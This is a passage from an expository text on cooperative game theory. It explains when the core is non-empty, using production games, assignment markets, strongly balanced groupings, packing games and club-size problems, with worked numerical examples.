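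Owen found a stable division by putting a price on each resource. The prices must be non-negative and high enough that the resources needed to make one unit of any product cost at least what the product sells for. Among all such prices, Owen's division uses those that minimize the total cost of the whole population's resources. Finding them is the dual of the production problem, so by the duality theorem this minimum cost equals v(N). Each agent receives the cost of the resources they bring, so the payments add up to v(N).

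No group can do better by leaving. At these prices, no product sells for more than its ingredients cost, regardless of who owns them. A group that leaves can therefore earn no more than the cost of the resources it uses, and its members already receive the cost of everything they own. The same argument applies to every subgroup, with prices set for that subgroup, so linear production games are totally balanced.

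Consider a workshop that makes tables and chairs. A table takes 2 units of wood and 1 of labour and sells for 5. A chair takes 1 unit of wood and 1 of labour and sells for 3. Agent 1 has 4 units of wood, agent 2 has 2 of wood and 1 of labour, and agent 3 has 3 of labour. If w and l are the prices of wood and labour, the requirements are

2w + l ≥ 5
w + l ≥ 3

Both hold with equality at w = 2 and l = 1. At these prices, the agents' 6 units of wood and 4 of labour cost 16. Two tables and two chairs use up all the wood and labour and also sell for 16, so no production plan can earn more and no admissible prices give a lower cost. Agent 1 receives 8, agent 2 receives 5 and agent 3 receives 3.

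| Group | Wood | Labour | Best plan | Could earn | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | nothing | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 table | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | nothing | 0 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 table | 5 | 13 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 table, 2 chairs | 11 | 11 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 chairs | 6 | 8 |
| all | 6 | 4 | 2 tables, 2 chairs | 16 | 16 |

The core contains other divisions too. Agent 2 must receive exactly 5, but agents 1 and 3 can split the remaining 11 in any way that gives agent 1 between 0 and 10. Owen proved that as the population is replicated, the core shrinks towards the divisions that resource prices support, and that except in degenerate cases it reaches them after finitely many copies. In the workshop, three copies of each agent are enough to leave only the payments 8, 5 and 3 stable. If every copy of agent 1 receives more than 8, one of them can join two copies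 each of agents 2 and 3. Together they have 8 units of wood and 8 of labour, so they can make eight chairs and earn 24, which is more than they receive. If every copy of agent 1 receives less than 8, three of them and two copies of agent 3 can make six tables and earn 30, which is also more than they receive.

Resource prices are also much easier to find than a stable division of a general game. The linear programme behind the Bondareva–Shapley theorem has one weight for every group of agents. In *LP-Duality Theory and the Cores of Games*, Vazirani (2023) argues that, partly for this reason, the theorem had no useful consequences for algorithms. In the workshop there are only two prices to find, however many people bring wood and labour.

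*Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (2026) extends Owen's model to people who pool their budgets to pay for public goods, such as bus lines, and cannot compensate one another with money. Martínez Mori and Toriello prove that the core is non-empty if nobody places a negative value on any good. They also give an example where the core is empty because one person dislikes the good that the other two want most.

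### When production comes in whole units

Requiring the workshop to sell only whole tables and chairs does not change any group's value. For any whole numbers of units of wood and labour, some best plan already consists of whole tables and chairs. But suppose that a job takes two days of labour and pays 1, and that Ann, Ben and Carla have one day each. If they could do half a job for half the pay, they would do one and a half jobs and earn 1.5. The price of a day would be 1/2, and paying each person 1/2 would be a stable division. If they can do only whole jobs, the three together earn 1, the same as any two of them, so the core is empty.

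When jobs must be done whole, only one step of Owen's argument fails. Paying each agent 1/2 still leaves no group with a reason to leave, because requiring whole jobs can only lower what a group could earn. But these payments total 1.5, and the agents together earn only 1. *With whole units, the total value of the resources at Owen's prices can exceed v(N), so the agents may not earn enough to cover the payments set by those prices.* Duality still guarantees that this total equals the earnings of the best fractional plan, but the agents cannot carry out that plan.

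The averaging proof from the previous section fails at the same point. Martínez Mori and Toriello use it for divisible products, averaging the groups' production plans instead of the traders' bundles. If each of the three pairs has weight one half, the average plan is one and a half jobs, which the three agents cannot carry out because jobs come in whole units.

The core can be non-empty even when the best fractional plan earns more than the best whole-unit plan. If Ann owned all three days of labour, the best whole plan would earn 1 and the best fractional plan 1.5, but paying Ann 1 would be stable, because Ben and Carla could earn nothing without her. A gap always leaves the core empty when each agent brings a single unit of a resource that nobody else has, such as their own participation, and each product takes one unit from some of the agents and nothing from the rest. In *Full characterization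 of core for nonlinear optimization games*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove, for a class of games that includes these, that the core is non-empty exactly when the true optimum equals the value of the linear programme that allows fractions. Xiaotie Deng and colleagues had shown this in 1999 for games in which the earnings from different products add up.

This is because the agents whose units go into a product can make it without anyone else. A stable division must therefore pay them at least what the product sells for, which is also the requirement on resource prices. Any stable payments are then admissible prices, so their total is at least the lowest cost, which equals the best fractional earnings. This reasoning does not apply to Ann's case, because she owns three units of the same resource and cannot leave with some of them while staying with the rest.

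When earnings add up, the condition is that some optimal solution to the fractional problem uses only whole units. Du and colleagues show that this is not enough when products reduce one another's earnings. In their example, two agents can each earn 1 alone, but making both products earns 0 in total, so the best they can do together is make one product and earn 1. A linear programme that ignores this interference has a whole-number solution in which both products are made and earn 2. Yet the core is empty, because each agent can demand 1 and they have only 1 to share.

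For some games with indivisible agents, the linear programme always has a whole-number optimal solution. The best-known example is the assignment game, in which every working pair consists of one agent from each of two sides, such as a buyer and a seller. Vazirani notes that Shapley and Shubik's proof that the core of this game consists of the dual prices depends on this property. The property follows from which pairs can form, whatever the pairs earn.

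## Lists of permitted groups that guarantee a stable division

In many markets only certain groups can earn anything, such as a buyer together with a seller. Some lists of productive groups guarantee a non-empty core no matter how much each listed group earns. Every list in this section includes each agent as a group of one, because anyone can stay alone. A group that is not on the list earns only what its members can earn by splitting into listed groups. Because the agents work in separate groups, a list guarantees a stable division if the partition value equals the fractional value for every choice of earnings.

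### Buyers and sellers

Shapley and Shubik (1971), in *The Assignment Game I*, studied a market in which each seller owns one house and each buyer wants one. If an owner values a house at $18,000 and a buyer values it at $23,000, the two together gain $5,000 by trading, whatever price they agree on. If the buyer values it less than the owner does, the pair gains nothing. A larger group can do no better than split into trading pairs and pool the gains.

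The linear programme for this market lets people trade fractions of houses, as long as nobody sells or buys more than one house in total. Allowing fractions never raises the maximum total gain. In any plan with fractional trades, we can follow those trades from person to person until the trail either closes a loop or stops at both ends. A loop alternates between buyers and sellers, so it has an even number of trades. We can therefore raise every second trade by a small amount and lower the others by the same amount without changing anyone's total. The total gain changes at a constant rate, so either this shift or its reverse does not reduce it. We continue in that direction until some trade reaches 0 or 1. The same method works for a trail with two ends, because the person at each end takes part in only one fractional trade and has capacity to spare. Each shift removes at least one fraction,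 so after finitely many shifts only whole trades remain.

The three pairs of Ann, Ben and Carla form a loop of three trades, and one cannot alternately raise and lower the trades around a loop with an odd number of them.

*Equitable Core Imputations via a New Adaptation of The Primal-Dual Framework* (Vazirani, 2024) gives the algebraic version of this argument. It uses a table with a row for each person and a column for each possible pair, with a 1 where the person belongs to the pair and a 0 elsewhere. In a two-sided market, every square block of this table has determinant 0, 1 or −1. Each corner of the set of fractional plans solves equations with these coefficients. Solving them means dividing by 1 or −1, so the corners contain only whole numbers. For Ann, Ben and Carla the determinant is 2, which is why they get half-time pairs.

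Two houses and two buyers from Shapley and Shubik's numerical example are enough to compute a core. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| House | Worth to owner | Worth to buyer A | Worth to buyer B | Gain with A | Gain with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 23 | 26 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 | 24 | 7 | 9 |

The best plan sells house 1 to buyer B and house 2 to buyer A, for a total gain of 15. The opposite plan gains 14. In a stable division, each trading pair keeps exactly its own gain. If the owner of house 1 receives a and the owner of house 2 receives b, then buyer B receives 8 − a and buyer A receives 7 − b. The pairs that do not trade must have no reason to:

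a + (7 − b) ≥ 5
b + (8 − a) ≥ 9

Together these mean that b exceeds a by at least 1 and at most 2. For example, if a = 3 and b = 4.5, buyer A gets 2.5 and buyer B gets 5, and house 1 sells for 21 and house 2 for 19.5. House 1 is worth 1 more than house 2 to buyer A and 2 more to buyer B, so when it sells for between 1 and 2 more than house 2, buyer A is at least as well off with house 2 and buyer B with house 1.

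The core also contains the prices 18 and 16, which are best for both buyers, and 24 and 22, which are best for both sellers. Shapley and Shubik proved that every assignment game has one stable division that is best for every buyer and one that is best for every seller.

Vazirani proves that an agent is paid in some stable division exactly when the agent trades in every optimal plan, so people the market can do without receive nothing. In a horse market example that Shapley and Shubik took from Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, eight sellers and ten buyers trade five horses at a single price between $21 and $21.50. The sixth-keenest buyer, who would pay $21, gets no horse and no money, even though he helps the sellers: without him, the lower limit on the price would drop to $20. Shapley and Shubik saw this as a weakness of the core as a theory of bargaining.

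### The test for a list

Assignment games, like other games with small teams, are usually not convex, but the list of permitted pairs guarantees them a non-empty core. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Cores of Partitioning Games* (1982), identified which lists have this property. As Wooders reports their result, *a list gives a non-empty core for every choice of earnings exactly when every balanced collection drawn from it contains a partition of the agents*. Such a list is called *strongly balanced*.

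One direction follows from the previous results on minimal balanced collections. If every balanced collection contains a partition, then every minimal balanced collection is a partition, so the fractional value cannot exceed the partition value.

For the other direction, suppose some balanced collection on the list contains no partition. Let each group in the collection earn 1 per member and all other groups on the list earn 0. With its balancing weights, the collection earns 1 for each agent, or n in total. A partition could earn n only if all its groups came from the collection, and no such partition exists. The fractional value is therefore higher than the partition value, so the core is empty.

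Two-sided pairs pass the test. Starting from a balanced collection of pairs and single people, the shifting argument uses only pairs that already have positive weight and leaves people alone only if they already spent some time alone, so it ends with a partition made of groups from the original collection. The three pairs of Ann, Ben and Carla fail because they are balanced when each has weight one half, but any two of them share a person, so they contain no partition.

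Kaneko and Wooders wrote that their conditions "appear extremely restrictive". Adding a single pair to a two-sided list can break the guarantee. If two buyers can also earn money with each other, then they and any seller can all pair up with one another, and for some earnings the core is empty.

### Neighbours on a line

Lists that include larger groups can also guarantee a stable division. Joseph Greenberg and Shlomo Weber introduced the *consecutive game*, in which agents stand in a line and only unbroken runs of neighbours may form groups. Suppose four farms lie along a road, the groups below earn the amounts shown, and other runs earn nothing extra. Farms 1 to 4 receive 1, 4, 2 and 2.

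| Group | Farm 1 | Farm 2 | Farm 3 | Farm 4 | Earns | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | ● | ● | | | 5 | 5 |
| 34 | | | ● | ● | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | ● | | | | 0 | 1 |
| 234 | | ● | ● | ● | 8 | 8 |

Giving each of the four groups half weight is the same as mixing two partitions equally. The partition into 12 and 34 earns 9 and the partition into 1 and 234 earns 8, so the half-time plan earns their average, 8.5.

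Every balanced collection of runs contains a partition, and we can build one from left to right. We start with any group that contains farm 1. If it ends at farm 2, we need a group that starts at farm 3. The weights of the groups containing farm 2 add up to 1, and so do the weights of the groups containing farm 3. Since one group contains farm 2 but not farm 3, some other group must contain farm 3 but not farm 2. That group is a run, so it starts at farm 3 and fits next to the first one. Repeating this step covers the whole line.

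### Networks without cycles

The argument also works on branching networks. In the *communication games* of Roger Myerson, a group can work together only if links between its own members connect them all. Here is a network of five people:

```
A --- B --- D --- E
      |
      C
```

A, B and C may form a group, but A and C may not form one without B. Suppose ABC earns 9, DE earns 4, BCD earns 12, and no other connected group earns more than its parts. The best partition is ABC and DE, which earns 13. In a stable division, ABC must share 9 and DE must share 4, while B, C and D must receive at least 12 in total. A and E can therefore receive at most 1 between them. One stable division pays A and E 0.5 each, B 4.5, C 4 and D 3.5.

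In a network without cycles, any balanced collection of connected groups contains a partition. If the collection includes BCD and a link joins B to A, some group in the collection must contain A but not B, because the collection is balanced and BCD contains B but not A. Every path from A to BCD goes through B, so this new group, being connected, lies entirely on A's side of the link and cannot overlap BCD. The same reasoning gives a group for E, and on larger networks it continues outward until everyone is covered. A line is the simplest case. If the network has several disconnected parts, the argument applies to each part.

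A single cycle in the network removes the guarantee. If k people are linked in a ring, the k − 1 people who remain after leaving out any one of them form a connected group. Like the four groups of three among four people, these k groups are balanced, but any two of them overlap, so they contain no partition. Anyone outside the ring can be added as a group of one. With k = 3, this is the game of Ann, Ben and Carla. So connected groups pass the test exactly when the network has no cycles.

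### Normal hypergraphs

A *hypergraph* is a set of points with a list of subsets of those points, so any list of permitted groups is a hypergraph whose points are the agents. *Strongly Balanced Cooperative Games* (Le Breton, Owen and Weber, 1992) proved that a list is strongly balanced exactly when its hypergraph is *normal*, a property László Lovász defined in 1972 in terms of colouring.

Colours can be read as time slots. Suppose we select some groups from the list and each holds one meeting. If the busiest person has d meetings, we need at least d slots, because nobody can attend two meetings at once. The hypergraph is normal if d slots are enough for every selection of groups. Lovász's work implies that d slots are then also enough when some groups meet several times. The hypergraph of the three pairs formed from Ann, Ben and Carla is not normal, because each person has only two meetings,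 but any two meetings share a person, so we need three slots.

The link to balanced collections comes from the earlier timetable problem, in which half-time pairs cannot always keep everyone busy. Suppose the weights in a balanced collection are all multiples of 1/m. If the number of times each group meets is m multiplied by its weight, everyone has exactly m meetings. If the hypergraph is normal, all the meetings fit into m slots. Everyone is busy in every slot, so the groups that meet in any one slot form a partition.

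Conversely, suppose the list is strongly balanced and the busiest person has d meetings. Add solo meetings for the others until everyone has d. The groups are now balanced, so they contain a partition, which can fill one slot. Everyone then has d − 1 meetings left, and repeating this step fills the remaining slots.

Normality also gives a quick way to rule out a list. The guarantee fails if the list contains several groups that all overlap one another but have no member in common, because each group then needs its own slot, while no person belongs to all of them. With runs on a line or connected groups on a network without cycles, groups that all overlap one another always have a common member.

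*Stable Families of Coalitions and Normal Hypergraphs* proves the same equivalence for games in which groups may be unable to divide their earnings freely. A list of groups that may object guarantees an acceptable outcome in all such games exactly when the list is normal, so the same lists offer a guarantee with or without transferable utility.

### Packing games

A list that fails the test can still give a stable division for some earnings. Suppose Ann and Ben earn 3 together and the other two pairs earn 1 each. If all three pairs work half-time, they earn 2.5 in total, which is less than Ann and Ben earn together full-time. Paying Ann and Ben 1.5 each gives a stable division.

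In a *packing game*, each project needs a particular set of agents and pays a fixed amount, and each agent can work on only one project. A group earns the most it can from projects that its own members can staff without overlap. In *Optimization Games on Graphs* (1997), and later in the journal article *Algorithmic Aspects of the Core of Combinatorial Optimization Games* (1999), Deng, Ibaraki and Nagamochi proved that the core of a packing game is non-empty exactly when some optimal solution of the linear programme uses only whole projects. This is the whole-number criterion mentioned earlier for pooled resources. It concerns one particular set of earnings, unlike strong balancedness.

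The two can give different results for the same groups. Deng and colleagues apply the criterion to a network of one-way roads, each with a different owner. Every route from the start to the destination earns 1, and each road can serve only one route. By Menger's theorem, the largest number of routes with no road in common equals the smallest number of roads whose closure would cut off the destination. Paying 1 to the owner of each road in such a smallest set is stable, because every route uses at least one of these roads. The core of this game is therefore never empty.

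The list of routes nevertheless fails the test for arbitrary earnings. Suppose the roads include three bridges, X, Y and Z. One route crosses X and then Y, another X and then Z, and a third Y and then Z, and they share no other road. If only these three routes pay, the bridge owners are in the same position as Ann, Ben and Carla, and the core is empty. If every route pays, one driver can take the third route across Y and then finish along the first, avoiding X and Z, while another driver uses X and Z. Both routes can then earn money at the same time, and paying 1 each to the owners of X and Y is stable.

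Liu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *The Core and the Nucleolus of S-T Transversal Games*, study a network whose nodes form two classes, such as suppliers and customers. Each link has its own owner. A contract pays 1 and needs a set of links, called a connector, that gives every supplier a route to some customer and every customer a route to some supplier. Each link can serve only one contract. The fractional packing number is the most contracts the owners could complete if each link's time could be split among contracts. Using a packing theorem by Judith Keijsper and Alexander Schrijver, they show that the largest number of whole contracts the owners can complete is the fractional number rounded down. The core is therefore non-empty exactly when the fractional number is an integer.

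For example, suppose one supplier has a link to each of two customers. A contract needs both links, so the fractional number is 1, and their two owners can share the payment in any way. If a link is added between the customers, any two of the three links are enough for a contract, and the fractional number rises to 3/2. The owners can still complete only one contract, so the total payment does not change, but the core is now empty.

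This requires links within a class. If all links run between suppliers and customers, the fractional number equals the smallest number of links at any node, which is always an integer. Giving 1 to each link at that node is stable, since every contract needs at least one of them.

If one class has a single member, the smallest connectors are the *spanning trees*, the sets of links that connect all the nodes without a cycle. Suppose n towns are all linked to one another. There are n(n − 1)/2 links and each tree uses n − 1 of them, so at most n/2 trees can be formed without sharing a link. If fractions of trees are allowed, the maximum is exactly n/2. The core is therefore non-empty when n is even and empty when n is odd and at least 3. With four towns, the six links split into two separate trees, and paying each link 1/3 is stable.

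Spanning trees are one example of the *bases* of a matroid, a structure that generalizes linear independence. All bases of a matroid have the same size, and if one base loses a member, some member of any other base can replace it. In *Matroid Packing Games* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a group earns 1 for each separate base that its members can form. The core is again non-empty exactly when the fractional and whole packing numbers are equal, and the paper also gives a test that needs no fractions.

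Given any largest collection of disjoint bases, agents in none of them must receive 0 in a stable division. If agent i could replace agent j in j's base, i must receive at least as much as j; otherwise the base could do better by swapping j for i and leaving. So if a chain of such replacements leads from an agent to an unused agent, the first agent must also receive 0. The core is non-empty exactly when these rules don't force every agent to 0, and dividing the total equally among the agents not forced to 0 is then stable.

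Suppose a team needs one driver and two carers and earns 1 unit, and there are three drivers and four carers. They form two teams and leave one driver unused. The unused driver could replace either of the others, so all drivers receive 0. No driver can replace a carer, so each carer receives 1/2, and the division is stable. If a fifth carer arrives, there are still only two teams, and one carer is also unused. Every carer must then receive 0 too, but the teams earn 2 units that must be divided, so the core is empty.

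## Identical agents and unlimited resources: how group size empties the core

The guarantees of a non-empty core for buyers and sellers, or for neighbours on a line, depend on limits on who can work with whom. They disappear if any people can work together and only the size of a group matters. Suppose that any s out of n agents may form a group, for some s from 2 to n − 1. For any s + 1 agents, the groups of s among them, together with each remaining agent alone, are balanced but contain no partition, as with people linked in a ring. The core is therefore empty for some earnings.

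For identical agents, a simple rule determines when the core is empty. Suppose that there are n agents, that any group of s agents earns f(s), and that each group needs a resource, such as a van or an oven, that is in unlimited supply. Only agents are then scarce. The partition value is the largest sum f(s₁) + f(s₂) + … over all ways of dividing the n agents into groups of sizes s₁, s₂, ….

### The size criterion

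Let a be the highest average f(s)/s among all sizes s from 1 to n, and call s a *best size* if f(s)/s = a. The core is non-empty exactly when n is a sum of best sizes. The sum may use the same size several times or consist of n alone.

If *n* is such a sum, the agents can form groups of those sizes. Each group earns *a* per member, so everyone can receive *a*. No group can earn more than *a* per member, so no group blocks.

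For the converse, suppose that a division is stable, and let p be the average payment per agent. Each agent belongs to the same number of groups of size s, so these groups receive s × p on average. Because the division is stable, each group receives at least f(s), so p is at least f(s)/s. This holds for every size s, so p is at least a, and the total payment is at least n × a.

Stability requires the agents to earn n × a in total across their separate groups. A group of size s earns at most s × a, and it earns exactly that only if s is a best size. A partition therefore earns n × a only if all its groups have best sizes. If n is not a sum of best sizes, every partition earns less than n × a, and the core is empty.

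The fractional value of the game is n × a. Giving every group of one best size the same weight, set so that each agent's weights add up to 1, reaches this value because each agent then spends all their time in groups whose value per member is a. For five of Wooders's cooks, who need four people to make a $10 cake, a is $2.50 and the fractional value is the $12.50 found earlier.

If some best size is smaller than n, only the equal division can be stable. In a stable division, the groups of that size receive on average exactly what they earn, and none can receive less, so each receives exactly what it earns. Replacing one member of such a group with an outsider therefore leaves the group's total payment unchanged, so any two agents receive the same amount. As Wooders notes, eight cooks must each receive $2.50. With only four cooks, no smaller group can earn anything, so any division of the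 $10 that gives nobody a negative amount is stable.

When there is a single best group size s, a population larger than s has a stable division exactly when its size is a multiple of s. Bridge needs exactly four players, and Shubik (1971), in *The "Bridge Game" Economy*, used it as an example of indivisibility. If a table of four is worth something to its players and other groups are worth nothing, then 40 players have a stable division, but 41, 42 and 43 do not, however many tables and packs of cards there are.

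### Two best sizes, and a better technology

Suppose a group of three people can earn 3, a group of five can earn 5, and a group of any other size earns 0. If there are three people in total, the only best group size is 3, and if there are five or more, sizes 3 and 5 are both best, earning an average of 1 per person.

The core is empty only when there are four or seven people. With four, three of them can earn 3 while one is idle, but a stable division requires a total of 4. With seven, two groups of three earn 6 while one person is idle, but stability requires 7. Eight people can form a group of three and a group of five, nine can form three groups of three, and ten can form two groups of five. Adding groups of three to these covers every larger number, so the core is non-empty from eight people on. It is also non-empty for one or two people, who earn nothing and have no reason to object.

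If all the best sizes are multiples of some number d, the core is empty unless n is also a multiple of d. If d is the largest such number, every sufficiently large multiple of d is a sum of best sizes. For two best sizes s and t with no common divisor above 1, the largest number that is not such a sum is st − s − t. This is 7 for groups of three and five, but 379 for groups of 20 and 21. Having two best sizes instead of one can therefore guarantee a stable division for every large enough population, though the population may have to be much larger than either group.

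Now suppose a better technology raises the earnings of a group of five from 5 to 5.5 and changes nothing else. The highest average earnings per person become 1.1, which only groups of five reach. With five or more people, the core is non-empty only if the number of people is a multiple of five. The table compares the most that the people can earn with the total they would need for a stable division.

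| People | Earn, old technology | Need, old technology | Earn, new technology | Need, new technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.6 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 |

With six people, the better technology doesn't raise the most they can earn in total, which is still 6 from two groups of three. But any five of them can now leave and earn 5.5, or 1.1 each, which leaves the sixth person with nothing. A group of three earns 3, so the sixth person can offer two of the five 1.2 each to form a new group and keep 0.6. The other three then form their own group and take 1 each. All six are back in two groups of three, and five of them can again earn more by leaving together.

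With eight people, total earnings rise from 8 to 8.5, which is enough to pay everyone more than the old stable payment of 1. But any such division is unstable, because some five people receive less than the 5.5 they could earn on their own.

A much smaller improvement has the same effect. If five people earn 5.01, five is again the only best size, and six people no longer have a stable division, although they fall only 0.012 short of the total they need. Any shortfall, however small, rules out a stable division, but the shortfall per person becomes negligible in large populations.

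The core becomes empty because the improvement is uneven across group sizes. If a group of three also earns a tenth more, 3.3, then three and five are both best sizes again, and the core is non-empty for any number of people from eight up. If one person alone can earn 1.1, the core is non-empty for every number of people, because any number can be split into groups of one.

### Parcels in vans

The same problem arises when people share costs. Suppose three people each have a parcel that fills half a van, and they can hire any number of vans for 1 each. Two parcels fit in one van, so three parcels need two vans, which cost 2.

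No pair will accept a total charge above 1, because the two could hire their own van. Adding the three pairs' limits, as for Ann, Ben and Carla, shows that the three people can be charged at most 1.5 in total, less than the cost of 2.

The two games are the same if a group's earnings are measured as its savings. A person who ships alone pays 1 and saves 0. Two people who share a van save 1 between them, and three people still save only 1, because the third parcel needs its own van.

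With three parcels and vans that hold two each, extra vans would not make the core non-empty, because there are too few parcels to fill the second van. A fourth parcel would fill it and make the core non-empty. If each van holds k parcels of equal size and there are more than k parcels, the core is non-empty only when the number of parcels is a multiple of k.

Smaller vans can help, depending on their price. If a van for one parcel costs 0.5, each person can pay 0.5, whether they ship alone or share. Three parcels then cost 1.5, which is the most that three people can pay in total before some pair would do better by leaving. If the small van costs 0.6, the cheapest plan costs 1.6, which is above that limit, so the core is empty again. The small van wastes no space, but it costs more per parcel than a shared van.

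### Production that takes two people

*The Epsilon Core of a Large Replica Game* (Wooders, 1983) gives an example from production. Each person owns one unit of a material, which is worth nothing to them unless they turn it into a product. One unit of material makes one unit of product, but only two people working together can make it, and a third person only gets in their way.

A group with an even number of people can therefore make one unit per member, while a group with an odd number makes one unit fewer than it has members, so its output per member is below 1. An odd number of people cannot be split entirely into even-sized groups, so for more than two people the core is non-empty exactly when their number is even.

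The core of Wooders's economy can be empty even though preferences are convex, the set of production plans available to each group is convex, and larger groups can always do at least as well as their separate parts. A set of plans is convex if any mixture of two plans in the set is also in the set. The example matters because economists often rely on convexity to guarantee that stable outcomes exist.

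Convexity does not guarantee a non-empty core here because it applies to each group separately. A group can mix its own plans, but a balanced collection mixes the plans of different groups. Among three people, each pair can turn 2 units of material into 2 units of product. Adding half of each pair's plan gives a plan that turns 3 units of material into 3 units of product. No pair owns 3 units of material, and the three people together can make only 2 units of product from them. In the markets of Shapley and Shubik, by contrast, the whole market can always carry out the average of several groups' trades.

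The convexity of Wooders's example also depends on a slightly artificial assumption. A group with an odd number of members uses up one unit of material before it makes anything, and her definition does not let it use nothing and make nothing. If it could, its plans would not form a convex set, because half of a plan that turns 3 units into 2 would turn 1.5 units into 1, while the group can make only 0.5 from that amount. The assumption does not affect what the group can earn, since unused material is worthless, so the example still shows that convexity within every group is not enough to guarantee a non-empty core.

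Kovalenkov and Wooders (1997), in *Approximate cores of games and economies with clubs*, make the same point about economies in which people form groups. The core of the whole economy may be empty even if the members of each possible club, taken as a small economy of their own, meet all the conditions for a non-empty core. For example, each pair among Ann, Ben and Carla can divide 1 in many stable ways on its own, but the three together have no stable division.

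### Tasks with a threshold

In the threshold task games of *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions*, teams of agents choose among tasks. Each agent has some amount of a resource, such as working time, called its weight. A task of a given type needs a minimum total weight and pays a fixed amount, and extra weight earns nothing. There are infinitely many tasks of each type. If all agents have equal weights, each agent belongs to one team, and each team completes one task, these games meet the conditions of the size criterion.

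In the paper's example, three agents each have a weight of 2, and every task requires a total weight of 3 and is worth 1. One agent can't complete a task but two can, so this is the same game as that of Ann, Ben and Carla, and its core is empty.

The three agents have a total weight of 6, which is exactly what two tasks need. But two separate teams would need four agents, since each team needs two and uses only 3 of its 4 units. If agents could split their effort between tasks, three could complete both.

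Threshold tasks can also reproduce the groups of three and five. Suppose each agent has weight 1, one type of task needs a total weight of 3 and pays 3, and another needs 5 and pays 5. A group of four now earns 3 instead of 0, because three of its members can do the smaller task without the fourth. The highest average per agent and the group sizes that reach it stay the same, so four and seven agents still have no stable division. Raising the pay for the larger task to 5.5 has the same effect as the better technology above.

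When agents have unequal weights, their number alone no longer determines whether the core is empty. In another of the paper's examples, one agent has a weight of 9 and two have a weight of 1. Tasks that need a total weight of 8 pay 100, and tasks that need 2 pay 1. The strongest agent works alone and keeps 100, the other two work together and share 1, and no group can earn more by regrouping. The core is therefore non-empty, even though there are three agents, as in the empty case, because every agent has a task.

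### The integer problem in clubs and towns

The same difficulty arises in the theory of clubs and local public goods, where economists call it the *integer problem*. The members of a club share something, such as a swimming pool, and can keep others out. A local public good, such as a park, serves the residents of one town. In *Approximate Cores of Replica Games and Economies*, Shubik and Wooders (1983) describe how the benefit per member of a pool first rises with membership, because new members share the cost and add company, and then falls as the pool gets crowded.

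Shubik and Wooders give an example with identical residents whose best town has eight people. Each resident owns 8 units of an ordinary good. A town of s people turns x units of it into x units of a local public good, and its residents consume the other 8s − x units. A resident who consumes y units has a utility of x × y, minus a crowding cost of s². The town's total utility is therefore

x(8s − x) − s³.

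The best choice is x = 4s, which spends half of the ordinary good on the public good and gives f(s) = 16s² − s³. The average per resident, 16s − s², is highest at s = 8.

| Residents | Total utility | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 6 | 360 | 60 |
| 7 | 441 | 63 |
| 8 | 512 | 64 |
| 9 | 567 | 63 |
| 10 | 600 | 60 |

With up to eight people, a single town of everyone is the best size, so the core is non-empty. With more than eight, the core is non-empty only if everyone can live in towns of exactly eight.

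Nine people do best in a single town, with a total utility of 567. Nobody is idle or homeless, and an equal division gives everyone 63. But any eight of them could leave and get 64 each. The ninth would then be alone with a utility of 15, and would accept much less than 64 to rejoin them.

The ninth resident adds 55 to the town's total, so the other eight can keep their 64 each if the newcomer accepts 55. This division is not stable either, because the newcomer and any seven of the others could form a town of eight and earn 512. Those eight currently receive 7 × 64 + 55 = 503, so by leaving they would gain 9 units to share.

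The theory of clubs began with models whose assumptions rule out this problem. Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that people reveal what they want from local government by moving to the town whose taxes and services suit them best, and James Buchanan published a theory of clubs in 1965. *Tiebout jurisdictions and clubs* (Sandler 2023) lists the assumptions of both. Tiebout assumed that every town has a size at which the cost per resident is lowest, and that towns below that size try to attract people while towns above it try to keep them out. Buchanan assumed that clubs can be copied and that the whole population fits into them with nobody left over.

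Sandler credits Mark Pauly (1967) and Martin McGuire (1974) with the connection to the core. When there is a single best club size, the size criterion is whether the population divides evenly into clubs of that size. If it does, the resulting arrangement is in the core. If it does not, some people outside the clubs want to change places with members.

Under McGuire's condition, a club has the best number of members when one more would add as much to its total cost as each member already pays. Newcomers lower the cost per person until the club reaches that size and raise it afterward. Shubik and Wooders give an example that measures benefits instead of costs. The eighth resident adds 71, more than the average of 63 among the first seven, while the ninth adds 55, less than the average of 64 among the first eight.

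The club size that is best for members may not be best for everyone. Elhanan Helpman and Arye Hillman pointed out in 1977 that when the population does not divide evenly into clubs, the choice of club size must account for outsiders as well as members. With nine people, a town of eight is best for its residents, but a single town of nine gives a higher total of 567, compared with 527 if the ninth person lives alone. Sandler notes that the solution that accounts for outsiders is not in the core.

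Differences in taste make the requirement harder to meet. Wooders (1988), in *Stability of Jurisdiction Structures*, explains that if people care only about the number of their neighbours, and there is one private good or the prices of private goods are fixed, each town in a core arrangement contains people of a single type. One can then find each type's best size separately. In Sandler's account of McGuire's model, the number of people of every type must be a multiple of that type's best size, which he calls "a tall order". If three types have best sizes of 8, 12 and 20, each population must be divisible by its own best size, and a single newcomer of any type can leave the core empty. If people also care which types their neighbours belong to, or if types complement one another as cooks and helpers do, the best size of a group depends on its composition.

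### When larger groups always do better

The core is non-empty for every number of people n if average earnings per person always rise with group size. In Wooders's public-good example, a group of s people earns s², or s each. If all n people stay together and split their earnings equally, each receives n, which is more than any smaller group could earn per person.

This game is also convex, because a person who joins a group of s people adds 2s + 1, which rises with s. If three people join one at a time, they add 1, 3 and 5, and paying them these amounts is stable. The core therefore contains very unequal divisions as well as the equal one, whereas it contains only the equal division when a population can split into several groups of the best size.

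The core can be non-empty even if average earnings per member are bounded. Suppose that a shared computer costs 1, can serve any number of people, and gives each user a gain of 1. A group of s people earns s − 1, and its average, 1 − 1/s, rises with every new member but never reaches 1. The whole population is again the only best size, and splitting the cost equally is stable. So a fixed cost alone does not empty the core. The vans also have a fixed cost of 1, but each holds only two parcels, and the core can be empty because a group that has filled one van must pay for another to grow.

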